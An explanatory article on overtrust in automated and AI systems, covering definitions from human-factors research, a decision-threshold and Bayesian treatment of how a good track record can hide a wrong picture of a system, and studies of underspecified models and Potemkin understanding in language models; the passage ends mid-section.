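# Overtrust in automated and AI systems: wrong beliefs about capability that stay hidden until a critical failure

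## What overtrust means

Overtrust means trusting a machine to do more than it can. For example, a driver whose car steers and keeps its speed on the motorway may believe that it will also brake for any obstacle. In two years of driving, the car has braked every time something was in the way, and she has never met an obstacle that its sensors cannot detect. Her belief has been false since she bought the car, but her experience will not contradict it until such an obstacle is in her lane.

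Overtrust is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers began with autopilots and factory controls and later turned to cars, robots and AI systems. The driver above is imaginary, but *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes a similar real case. A Tesla owner in China hit a car parked near the guardrail and survived. He admitted that he had not been watching the traffic. The company's promotion had led him to think he was buying a self-driving car, so he assumed it would identify dangers and react to them. The car had partial driving automation (level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE), which means that the system steers and keeps speed while the driver stays responsible and must supervise.

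### Trust, reliance and mental models

The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and could be harmed if it fails. Most later work uses this definition. Reliance means acting on that trust by letting the system do the task without checking or stepping in.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Lee and See found that some definitions treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, while others treat it as the vulnerable state itself. They organised these definitions using an older scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. An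 operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A person can therefore hold a false expectation for a long time without it showing in their behaviour.

A system's capability is what it can do across situations, including those where it has not yet been used. Its record is only the successes and failures a person has seen so far. To predict from that record how the system will perform in a new situation, the person needs a mental model, a picture of how the system works and where it succeeds or fails.

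Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, give this a mathematical form. A person entertains several pictures of the system at once and gives each a weight according to how likely she finds it. Her expectation of success is the weighted average:

believed success = sum over all pictures of (chance of success if the picture is true) × (weight of the picture)

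Suppose the driver assigns a probability of 0.995 to the possibility that the car brakes for almost anything, stopping for a stationary obstacle 999 times in 1,000. She assigns the remaining 0.005 to the possibility that it misses most stationary obstacles, stopping only once in ten times. She therefore believes the car will stop for a stationary obstacle with probability 0.995 × 0.999 + 0.005 × 0.1, or about 0.9945. If the second possibility is true, the actual probability is 0.1. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the believed and actual probabilities are equal. This is usually called calibrated trust.

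In theory, people build these pictures from more than a system's successes. Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the automation achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). In practice, success seems to matter a lot. Zahedi and colleagues told 21 people that a robot should always take the easiest way to put a purple block into a bowl, then showed them a video in which it ignored a purple block within easy reach and cleared red blocks off another one to use instead. The viewers' overall trust still rose, presumably because the block ended up in the bowl. The rise was too small to distinguish from chance only on the questions about how the robot worked. The group was small and the task harmless, so the result is suggestive at most, but it fits the driver, who has seen her car stop many times and has never had to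 ask how it decides to.

### Where the definitions differ

Lee and See treat overtrust as poor calibration. They draw a graph with the automation's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. Their example of distrust is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit. The graph doesn't show stakes, so a person who slightly overrates a spelling checker sits as far above the diagonal as one who slightly overrates an autopilot.

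*Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites a definition from robotics in which a person overtrusts when she misunderstands the risk of an action. She may underestimate the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss that a mistake would bring, or both. A 2017 conference paper, *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, also describes overtrust as trust that does not match the true risk, which can come from the situation as well as the system. For example, someone following a guide robot out of a burning building may judge the robot correctly but misjudge how dangerous the fire is.

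Ullrich and colleagues depart furthest from Lee and See. In their working definition, a person who "seemingly trusts—or at least uses" a system beyond its actual capabilities is overtrusting it, and they recommend the word for every such case, whatever the motive. They had a practical reason for this, because people in their experiment chose each day whether to check on a robot that was feeding a cat, and researchers can count such choices. They concede that the same choice can come from habit or a wish to believe as easily as from trust. The broad definition is useful to designers who want to prevent accidents whatever their cause, but it is a drawback for anyone studying whether people hold false beliefs, because it classes behavior as overtrust without establishing what the person believed.

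Aroyo and colleagues report on a workshop in 2020 at which about 25 people, from fields including law, philosophy, anthropology and robotics, tried to state necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust and found it difficult. They agreed that the word refers to situations in which people expect more of a system than its constraints allow. One participant thought the concept odd because it puts trust on a scale that continues past the optimum. This mostly stops being odd if the scale is a probability, since people can overestimate a system's chance of success just as a forecaster can overestimate the chance of sunshine.

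None of these definitions requires the error to be hidden. That idea, as used here, comes from a remark by Ullrich and colleagues that the discrepancy between what Tesla drivers expected and what the car could do "did not become obvious until there was a critical situation". They explain it with the example of a mother who lets her small child walk beside her without holding hands. Because the child has never run into the road, she concludes that it understands traffic. But what she has seen is also consistent with the child never having had a reason to run, such as a friend on the far pavement or a rolling ball, and that may be the real explanation.

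Earlier work on driver assistance came close to this. Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, complained that the field had no theory of how trust becomes excessive and proposed a model of it. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) then described overtrust along three axes, one of which is the driver's "chances of observation". A driver who rarely or never gets to observe a system at its limit is in the same position as the mother on the pavement.

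### An exact form

A little arithmetic connects the definitions. Let s be a kind of situation, such as "a stationary lorry in my lane". Let believed success, b(s), be the probability the person assigns to the system succeeding in s, and let actual success, c(s), be the true probability. If she relies on the system, she gains G when it succeeds and loses L when it fails, both compared with not relying on it. For the driver, not relying on the system means braking herself.

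By her own lights, relying is worth b(s) × G − (1 − b(s)) × L on average. This is above zero exactly when

b(s) > t, where t = L / (L + G).

The rule is a rearrangement of the one Zahedi and colleagues use, in which a person accepts an agent's decision if she expects a better outcome from accepting it than from rejecting it. Gains and losses are measured relative to not relying, so they already account for any loss from rejecting the decision. If G = 1 (a little rest on the motorway) and L = 99 (a crash), then t = 0.99, and she should rely only if she expects fewer than one failure in a hundred.

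Overtrust in s means that b(s) is above t while c(s) is below it. Relying on the system then looks worthwhile to her but is a mistake. With the earlier figures, b(s) = 0.9945 and c(s) = 0.1, she expects to gain about 0.45 each time she leaves a stationary obstacle to the car, but she actually loses 89 on average. Her average loss is (t − c(s)) × (L + G), so it grows with the stakes and with how far the actual success rate falls below the threshold.

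Overtrust in this sense requires more than poor calibration. Someone who puts the car's chance of success at 0.95 when it is really 0.6 is badly wrong, but both figures are below 0.99, so she should brake for herself either way. Someone who believes 0.9999 when the truth is 0.995 is also wrong, but relying on the car is still the right choice. If the loss rises to 999, for example because she starts using the system on a road with cyclists, the threshold rises to 0.999 and the same belief about the same car becomes overtrust. Whether someone overtrusts a system therefore depends on the situation and what is at stake.

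The rule assumes that a person can compare a nap and a crash on one scale and that she judges choices by their average outcome. Many people would refuse to do either when death is a possible outcome. The yes-or-no test also ignores the size of an error. At a threshold of 0.99, believing a probability is 0.991 when it is 0.989 counts as overtrust, though the expected loss is only 0.1. The threshold is best used to judge whether an error matters, and the loss formula to calculate how much.

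The risk definition from robotics fits into this scheme. A person who underestimates the chance of a mistake has a b(s) that is too high. A person who underestimates the loss has the right b(s) but too low an L, which makes her threshold too low. Suppose she puts the loss from a failure at 9 when it is really 99. Her own threshold is then 0.9. If she correctly believes that the system succeeds 95 times in 100, she will rely on it and expect to gain 0.5 on average, but she will actually lose 4. She has misjudged the road or her own chances in a crash, but she is right about the machine. Under the exact form, she has misjudged the stakes rather than overtrusted the system, although the robotics definition counts this as overtrust.

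The two errors can also combine to make a driver rely on the system when neither error alone would. Suppose the system's actual success rate is 0.97, but she believes it is 0.985 and imagines a loss of 49, which gives her a private threshold of 0.98. She relies on the system because 0.985 is above that threshold. If she had known the true loss, her threshold would have been 0.99, and she would have kept her hands on the wheel. She would also have done so if she had known the true success rate, because 0.97 is below even her private threshold.

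### Overtrust and its neighbours

Several other terms describe roughly the same accidents, and authors often use them interchangeably. The closest to overtrust is overreliance, but Inagaki and Itoh object to treating the two as synonyms. In their scheme, overtrust is an error in diagnosing the situation, and overreliance is an error in selecting an action. They describe overreliance by the type of action, the benefits the driver expects from it and the time the system leaves her to intervene. In the notation above, a person over-relies when she leaves the task to the system although c(s) is below t. Overtrust is one reason she might do so, but not the only one.

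Complacency means checking a system less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. Aroyo and colleagues describe it as a loss of vigilance, and think of overtrust as more active, since the person assumes the system has an ability it lacks. A driver may know that her car misses stationary objects and still look at her phone. Finding out how often such inattention explains crashes takes experiments on drivers, because accidents alone seldom show what the person believed. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew may have been sure of the position, or may simply not have checked it.

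Overtrust is also different from having a trusting nature. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The high scorers' better performance surprised the field. Lee and See cautiously suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

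Automation bias has two meanings. Ullrich and colleagues use it for the tendency to defer to a machine when other information conflicts with it, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* uses it in much the same way for people who take advice from AI systems. Aroyo and colleagues use it for thinking that technology is more capable than it is, which is nearly the same thing as overtrust. The first, narrower meaning is more useful because it distinguishes automation bias from overtrust. It applies only to people who set aside contrary evidence, and the driver on the motorway has none. A clerk who doubts a program's verdict but signs it anyway, because clerks aren't blamed for agreeing with the program, shows automation bias without overtrust.

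Wishful thinking can cause any of these. Ullrich and colleagues connect it with dissonance theory, the idea in psychology that people bring their beliefs into line with what they do or want to do. A smoker who does not want to stop may decide that nobody has fully proven the harm. A traveller who would rather go on safari than check on the cat may decide that the feeding robot never fails. Such a belief is overtrust if the wish actually raises b(s) above the threshold, but not if the person only talks that way and would not bet on it. Whether the belief came from a wish probably matters a good deal for prevention, because a driver who made an honest inference from a good record has no reason to resist the news that the record was misleading, while someone who wants to believe in the system may.

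### Four test cases

Suppose a driver knows his car's limits and takes his hands off the wheel anyway. He believes the car has a 0.9 chance of managing a stretch of mountain road, and he is right. Ullrich and colleagues would call this overtrust because he uses the system beyond its capability. Under the exact form of the definition it is not, because his belief b(s) equals the car's actual capability c(s). Ullrich and colleagues also mention drivers who posted YouTube videos of themselves playing games or riding hands-free, and suggest that the hope of reward from an audience overcame their hesitation. If an audience raises the driver's gain from 1 to 20, the chance of success he needs before letting go falls from 0.99 to about 0.83, so 0.9 is enough. People in oncoming cars share the risk without having agreed to it. Teaching him how the sensors work would tell him nothing new, which is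 the practical reason for leaving him out of the definition.

His opposite overestimates the system and never relies on it. She is certain that the car could drive her home, with b(s) at 0.999 against an actual 0.5, but she drives herself because she enjoys it. A definition of overtrust based on use would miss her error. Lee and See would place her well above the diagonal, and under the exact form she also overtrusts the car without overrelying on it. Her error does no harm until one night she is too tired to enjoy driving and lets the car drive. Together with the gambler, she shows that behaviour can mislead an observer in both directions, so a study that records only what people do needs separate evidence of what they believe.

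Someone can trust a system appropriately and still be unlucky. Suppose relying on a system is justified when it succeeds at least 99% of the time, and a person correctly judges that this one succeeds 99.9% of the time. If she relies on it and it fails, she has not overtrusted it. Far more often, someone relies on a system that succeeds only 90% of the time when 99% was called for, and takes each success as proof of good judgement. A single outcome is therefore little evidence of whether someone overtrusted. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection to their own experiment, in which the robot fed the cat reliably for weeks before it failed. One might call the design unfair, they concede, since everybody would trust a machine with such a record.

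A fatal failure is bad luck in this sense only if nothing distinguished that occasion beforehand. If a component fails at random once in 1,000 trips, whatever the kind of trip, c(s) is 0.999 for every kind. If the system fails whenever a stationary lorry blocks the lane, c(s) is close to zero in those situations and close to one elsewhere, and a driver who knew this could anticipate the failure. So s has to be a kind of situation that a person could recognise before relying on the system. If s were described finely enough to pick out a single event, the system would either succeed or fail, and a true probability in between would have no use.

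The last case is a driver who is right about the average failure rate but wrong about where the failures occur. Out of 10,000 situations, the car always handles 9,990 and always fails in the other ten, all of which involve stationary obstacles. She believes it succeeds with probability 0.999 in every situation, so her trust matches its average capability. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because a wide range of capability corresponds to a single level of trust, and low temporal specificity, because it doesn't change with the context. In the ten situations with stationary obstacles, b(s) is 0.999 and c(s) is zero, so she overtrusts the car.

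Her correct average does help her. With G = 1 and L = 99 throughout, relying on the system every time gains her 9,990 and loses her 990, a net gain of 9,000. A driver who knew about stationary obstacles and braked for those ten herself would keep all 9,990. But stakes are seldom the same throughout, and a lorry across the lane at motorway speed is worse than most failures. If the loss is 9,999 in each of those ten situations, the driver who relies on the system every time ends up with a net loss of 90,000, even though her average is correct.

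## Why a good record can hide a wrong picture of the system

A mother whose child has never run into the road cannot tell from that record whether the child understands the danger or has simply never had a reason to run. In either case, the child would have behaved the same way on every walk so far. The difference would show if a ball rolled into the road, because only a child who understands the danger would stay on the pavement.

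People who reason about machines can go wrong at the same point. Written out as an argument, the difficulty is this:

1. A person's record of a system comes only from the situations she has met.
2. Several accounts of how the system works predict the same behaviour in those situations.
3. These accounts predict different behaviour in some situations she has not met.
4. She therefore cannot use the record to decide which account is true.

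An account here means one of the rival pictures a person might hold of the system. The conclusion applies only to the record. The mother could also ask the child why it stays on the pavement, or watch what it does when a ball rolls across a quiet yard, and she would learn something that a hundred more walks might not teach her.

### What gets into a record

A record covers only the situations a person has met, and it is easy to miss how far she chooses them herself. A mother who takes her child's hand when she sees a ball game ahead doesn't learn what the child would have done alone, just as a driver who brakes for every stationary lorry never finds out what her car would have done. Their caution keeps events that might have corrected their beliefs out of their records.

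A system's record also depends on whether its users notice its failures. A driver knows at once when her car has hit something, but someone who asks a language model for the bending force in a beam may not realize that the answer is wrong, and will then count it as a success. The user may therefore see a perfect record even after the system has failed several times.

### Different systems with the same record

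Several accounts of how a system works can fit the same record, and in machine learning the rival accounts often describe systems that people have actually built. In ordinary photographs a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a program that identifies objects by shape and one that identifies them by texture give the same answers. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a test in which researchers separated the two cues with a picture of a cat-shaped animal in elephant skin. People call the animal a cat, but most of the networks, which had been naming cats correctly, called it an elephant.

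Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics to describe such cases. Competence is the set of internal rules that explain what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Two systems can match in performance but differ in competence. This difference need not be permanent. Networks didn't need to use shape to classify ordinary photographs, but they learned to use it when other researchers trained them on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the right answer.

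Engineers usually test a trained model on data that they held back from training but drew from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test. They trained one image classifier 50 times and changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes, among other things, the model's starting values. On ordinary test photographs the 50 models performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

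The spread between models matters more here than the fall in the average. If all 50 models had lost the same amount, the explanation could simply be that pixelated pictures are harder. The spread means that some models coped better than others for reasons the ordinary test had not revealed.

The same group found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on this camera than on the standard test. Two versions gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one. A clinic with the familiar cameras could have used either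 version for years without learning how well calibrated it would be on the new type.

An epidemic model shows the reason most plainly, because it is visible in the equations. In the standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth = β − 1/D.

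Early case counts therefore determine the difference between β and 1/D, but not β or D individually. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early curves are the same, but by the standard formula for the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two such forecasts that fitted the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. Later case counts would show which forecast was right, but a government has to decide how many hospital beds to prepare before those counts come in.

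### What 500 good uses are worth

If the mother knows that no ball has ever rolled into the road, the record gives her no evidence of how the system responds to one. More often, a person does not know exactly which situations her record includes, and then it gives her some evidence. An invented example shows how much.

Suppose a buyer knows that her system is one of two kinds, broad or narrow. Both always handle ordinary situations. In one critical situation, the broad system succeeds 99% of the time and the narrow system 10% of the time. This situation comes up at random, once in 2,000 uses on average, and she can't tell afterwards whether she has met it unless the system fails.

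| | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Success in ordinary situations | 100% | 100% |
| Success in the critical situation | 99% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate per use | 0.0005% | 0.045% |
| Chance of no failure in 500 uses | 99.75% | about 80% |
| Average number of uses until the first failure | 200,000 | about 2,200 |
| Expected failures among 10,000 users with 500 uses each | 25 | 2,250 |

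She starts with even odds and sees no failure in 500 uses. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives her new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this record if broad) / (chance of this record if narrow).

The ratio is 0.9975 / 0.7985, or about 1.25. Her odds move from 1:1 to 1.25:1, so the probability that she has the broad system is about 56%. After 500 flawless uses, her believed success in the critical situation, averaged over the two kinds as in the formula of Zahedi and colleagues, should rise only from 0.545 to about 0.59.

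A perfect record is normal for the narrow system too. About 80% of its users still have one after 500 uses, nearly all because they have not yet met the critical situation. A user would need about 10,300 uses without a failure to become 99% sure that she has the broad system, which would take 14 years at two uses a day.

If she knew that all 500 uses had been ordinary, the record should not change her odds at all, because both kinds of system would certainly have produced it. A single success that she knew to be in the critical situation would raise her probability that the system is broad from 50% to about 91%, because a broad system is 9.9 times as likely as a narrow one to succeed there. She would need more than 5,000 unsorted uses to learn as much.

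The narrow system fails in 0.045% of all uses but in 90% of critical situations, a rate 2,000 times as high. These two rates are easy to confuse. Someone who hears that the system "works 99.95% of the time" and expects the same in a critical situation makes the same mistake as the earlier driver who was right only about her car's average. A common rule of thumb, which assumes no prior knowledge of the success rate, puts the chance of another success after n successes in n tries at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 500 uses without a failure, this gives 501/502, or about 0.998. That estimate is sound, and even a little low, for the next use from the same mix of situations, but it is about ten times the actual success rate of 10% in critical situations.

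The difference between the two systems is much easier to detect across many users than from one person's experience. If 10,000 people use the narrow system 500 times each, they will see about 2,250 failures in total, compared with about 25 for the broad system. Roughly 2,000 of the narrow system's users will see at least one failure, and the other 8,000 will see none. If each person uses the system twice a day, the narrow system will fail about nine times a day across all users, and the broad one about once every ten days. A manufacturer who collected these reports could tell the two apart within a week.

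The example makes the user's judgment easier than it usually is in practice. She has only two accounts to consider and knows exactly how often the critical situation arises. The example also assumes that everyone meets that situation equally often. In practice, one driver may pass roadworks every morning while another never does, and the second driver's record is then even weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

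### The rule of three

After n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n uses in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

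For 500 uses, the bound is 0.6%. The narrow system's overall failure rate is 0.045%, well below that, so the bound is correct. But it applies only to the mix of situations in which the 500 uses took place. Suppose the owner moves, and on her new roads the critical situation arises once in 20 uses instead of once in 2,000. The same system now fails in 4.5% of uses, more than seven times the bound. To show by the rule that a system fails less than 1% of the time in the critical situation, she would need about 300 successes in that situation, which would take about 600,000 uses on her old roads.

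A few successes rule out little, even when the mix of cases stays the same. Ullrich and colleagues imagine a mother who defends using unboiled tap water for baby food because all four of her children survived, and they remark that she may be right or just lucky. The 3/n rule is too rough for four cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53% on the risk of death. Her four children alone therefore cannot rule out a risk that no parent would accept. Good reasons to think the water safe would have to come from elsewhere, such as the waterworks or the experience of other families.

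Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this limit when regulators began to ask for extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what one may conclude from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the program, they derive

chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

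After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore give even odds on another 1,000. One requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. To give even odds on 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. According to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), requirements of this size prompted its authors' earlier paper.

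An observer who already has an opinion can reach high confidence sooner, but mostly because she was confident to begin with. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and is prepared to test for a thousand. She essentially has to believe in the million before she starts the test. The buyer in the invented example is in the same position. 500 good uses raise the probability she assigns to the broad system from 90% to about 92%, or from 10% to about 12%.

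The argument from equal predictions applies particularly well to software because software fails through design faults, and a fault shows only when a certain combination of events occurs. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. One installation will probably never reveal such a fault, while 10,000 installations in constant use would reveal each one about twice a year. They also cite the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

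They insisted that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They wrote that nobody could convert a figure from one environment to another because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software.

### Exams for people, taken by language models

A teacher whose student correctly defines a haiku will assume that the student can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this assumption usually works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, systematic ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore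 reveal every misunderstanding that people actually have.

The paper calls such a small set of questions a keystone. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid, with f\* as the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*, and if no smaller set would do. A language model may misunderstand concepts in ways no person does, so its f can agree with f\* on all of S and still differ elsewhere. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the villages of painted facades. This is a formal version of the argument from equal predictions, with exam questions in place of the situations met.

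Researchers tested whether language models that can define a concept can also apply it. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

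The published error rate for recognising examples is 0.55, but this is double the share of wrong answers, scaled so that pure guessing would score 1. The models were wrong about 27% of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The complaint about clarity is fair, but the finding still holds, because a user who takes a correct definition as proof of understanding will expect hardly any errors, not 27%.

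A more serious gap is the lack of measured human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. But some items were Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases, and ordinary readers who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with those labels. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a bias it calls "anthropofabulation", in which critics score machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do. Without human scores, we can't easily tell how much of the 27% is peculiar to machines.

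The LessWrong reply expressed more interest in another of the paper's measures, incoherence, and in whether it falls as models grow and reason more. The researchers had asked each model to write an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it was. They scored the disagreement from 0 (none) to 1 (as bad as chance). GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, whereas two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. These figures suggest that reasoning may help, but DeepSeek-R1 also failed 52% of the editing tasks, tying for the worst result. A model's answers can be consistent but wrong, so a user who asks it to check its own work may get false reassurance.

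All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have improved on some related weaknesses. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. The survey concludes that language models' understanding in use is "real but uneven". For example, a model may judge that a person breathing is plausible but a dentist breathing is not, according to the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026).

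*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a test of 14 recent models on pairs of engineering problems, in which one problem was consistent and the other had a single figure or premise changed to make it impossible. In 14 of 30 flawed problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that exposes the flaw but still drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it got wrong, and in five of those eight it still gave numbers for a state that cannot exist, such as the forces in a structure under a load that would already have brought it down. An engineer who has only given the models consistent problems will not have seen either kind of failure.

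Firestone argues, mainly in defense of machines, that a failure need not reveal a lack of competence. Babies drop their toys, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Likewise, in these results, a model that states the flaw and reports a solution anyway may have some of the competence the task needs. This makes little difference for trust, because the engineer relies on the answer, and c(s) is the chance that the answer is right, whatever the model could have said under other conditions.

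The same reply answers a wider objection to this kind of research. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics who ask whether language models truly "understand" are imposing the requirements of their own linguistic theories. They may be, but the user's problem does not depend on how "understand" is defined. She has seen the model do one thing well and expects it to do another, and that expectation is factually right or wrong. How people extend their beliefs in this way is a separate question, which experiments have studied.

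### Objections

A bridge's record is a guide to how it will handle similar loads, because a bridge responds smoothly to load. A bridge that has carried 40-tonne lorries for years will carry a 30-tonne lorry, even if no lorry of exactly that weight has ever crossed it. Engineers depend on this when they build things stronger than they need to be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software systems are, such as one that lands an aircraft automatically and one that flies it by wire.

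The evidence for machine-learning models is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their image classifiers on photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Among 30 versions of a larger classifier, those that did better on the ordinary test tended to do better on these photographs (a rank correlation of 0.47). For the 50 smaller models, the correlation was 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance. In a third case, the researchers built 1,000 formulas that predict eye pressure from genes. The formulas did about equally well on British people, and a formula's rank in that group was only weakly correlated with its rank on people from other backgrounds (0.135).

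So success in similar situations is evidence that a system will handle a new one, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the system groups situations the way the person does. To the driver, a lorry standing across her lane is much like the slow cars that her car has braked for. The rival accounts differ on whether the sensors also register it as similar, and she can't settle that by looking at the lorry.

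People can also study how a machine works instead of relying only on its record, and this can help a great deal. Epidemiologists narrow their forecasts with studies of how long patients stay infectious and how many people they meet. In the earlier example, if a hospital study showed that D is 10 days, only β = 0.3 would fit the early growth, which would rule out the small epidemic. Similarly, a driver who learns that her car's sensors ignore stationary objects can reject the belief that it brakes for every obstacle, even though her record with the car hasn't changed.

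Littlewood and Strigini note that a mathematical proof about a program applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Even full access to a trained model may not be enough to predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues had the design, data and weights of all 50 image classifiers, but they found out which ones coped with pixelation by testing them on pixelated pictures.

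The argument applies only when some rival account of the system is a serious possibility, so it does not rule out all learning from experience, which is the most general objection to it. Every belief about the future goes beyond the record, and one can always invent an account on which tomorrow is different, but that alone is no reason to distrust a car or a chair. The buyer gave even odds to the narrow system because such systems exist, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to think that a chair will hold her only on certain days.

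Under this argument, a person can still use a record to choose between the accounts. In the invented example, she can do so after some 10,000 uses, or after a few encounters with the critical situation. The fourth line of the argument is strictly true only if she has met no situation in which the accounts differ. Otherwise, how quickly she can choose depends on how often such situations arise.

### Can overtrust be reasonable?

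A person can overtrust a system without reasoning badly, because a belief can fit all the evidence the person has and still be false.

Suppose that relying on either of the two systems brings a gain of 1 when it works and a loss of 9 when it fails, so that relying on it is worthwhile only if its success rate is above 0.9. In the critical situation, the broad system meets this threshold and the narrow one does not. Suppose also that 100 buyers know that nine in ten systems on the market are broad, and that ten of these buyers get the narrow one. After 500 uses, about eight of the ten still have a perfect record, as do nearly all of the other 90. Everyone with a perfect record should then be about 92% sure that their system is broad, and should estimate its success rate in the critical situation at about 0.917, which is high enough to rely on it. The buyers with broad systems are right to do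 so. The eight with narrow systems overtrust them without having made any mistake in their reasoning, though this may be hard to believe after a failure.

Another buyer also has the narrow system but knows nothing about the market, and starts from even odds. After the same 500 uses, she can justify a figure of only 0.59. If she believes 0.998 instead, because she takes 500 successes out of 500 as sufficient evidence, she overtrusts the system through a faulty inference. An observer could not tell her apart from the eight, since they all have the same machine and the same record and leave it to do the task. They differ in what they knew before the first use. With these stakes, 500 good uses can bring a buyer over the threshold only if she was already at least 88% sure that her system was broad, so whether her trust is reasonable depends almost entirely on where that confidence came from. Market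 figures or an independent test would support it, but an advertisement for a self-driving car would not if the car on sale only steers and keeps its speed.

Even the eight have a reason to find out which kind of system they have. They expect to gain about 0.17 by relying on it each time the critical situation arises. If they knew which kind they had, they would rely only on a broad one, and their expected gain would be about 0.83. Their belief is reasonable, but it would also be reasonable to give up as much as 0.65 per critical situation to have it checked.

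## How trust grows over a run of successes

After 500 good uses, the buyer in the earlier example raised the probability that her system was broad only from 50% to 56%, because a narrow system would probably have produced the same record. Few people calculate like this. Ullrich and colleagues propose that every use of a system leaves an impression, each success adds some trust, and overtrust normally develops this way.

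### From typical tasks to harder ones

In their model, engineers build and test a system for certain tasks and conditions, with some margin for harder ones. Most tasks users then give it are about as difficult as the engineers expected, so it rarely fails. Users trust it more after each success, until their trust exceeds its capability. They then become more likely to use it in conditions it was not designed for, such as by switching on an autopilot on a winding mountain road, where it is more likely to fail.

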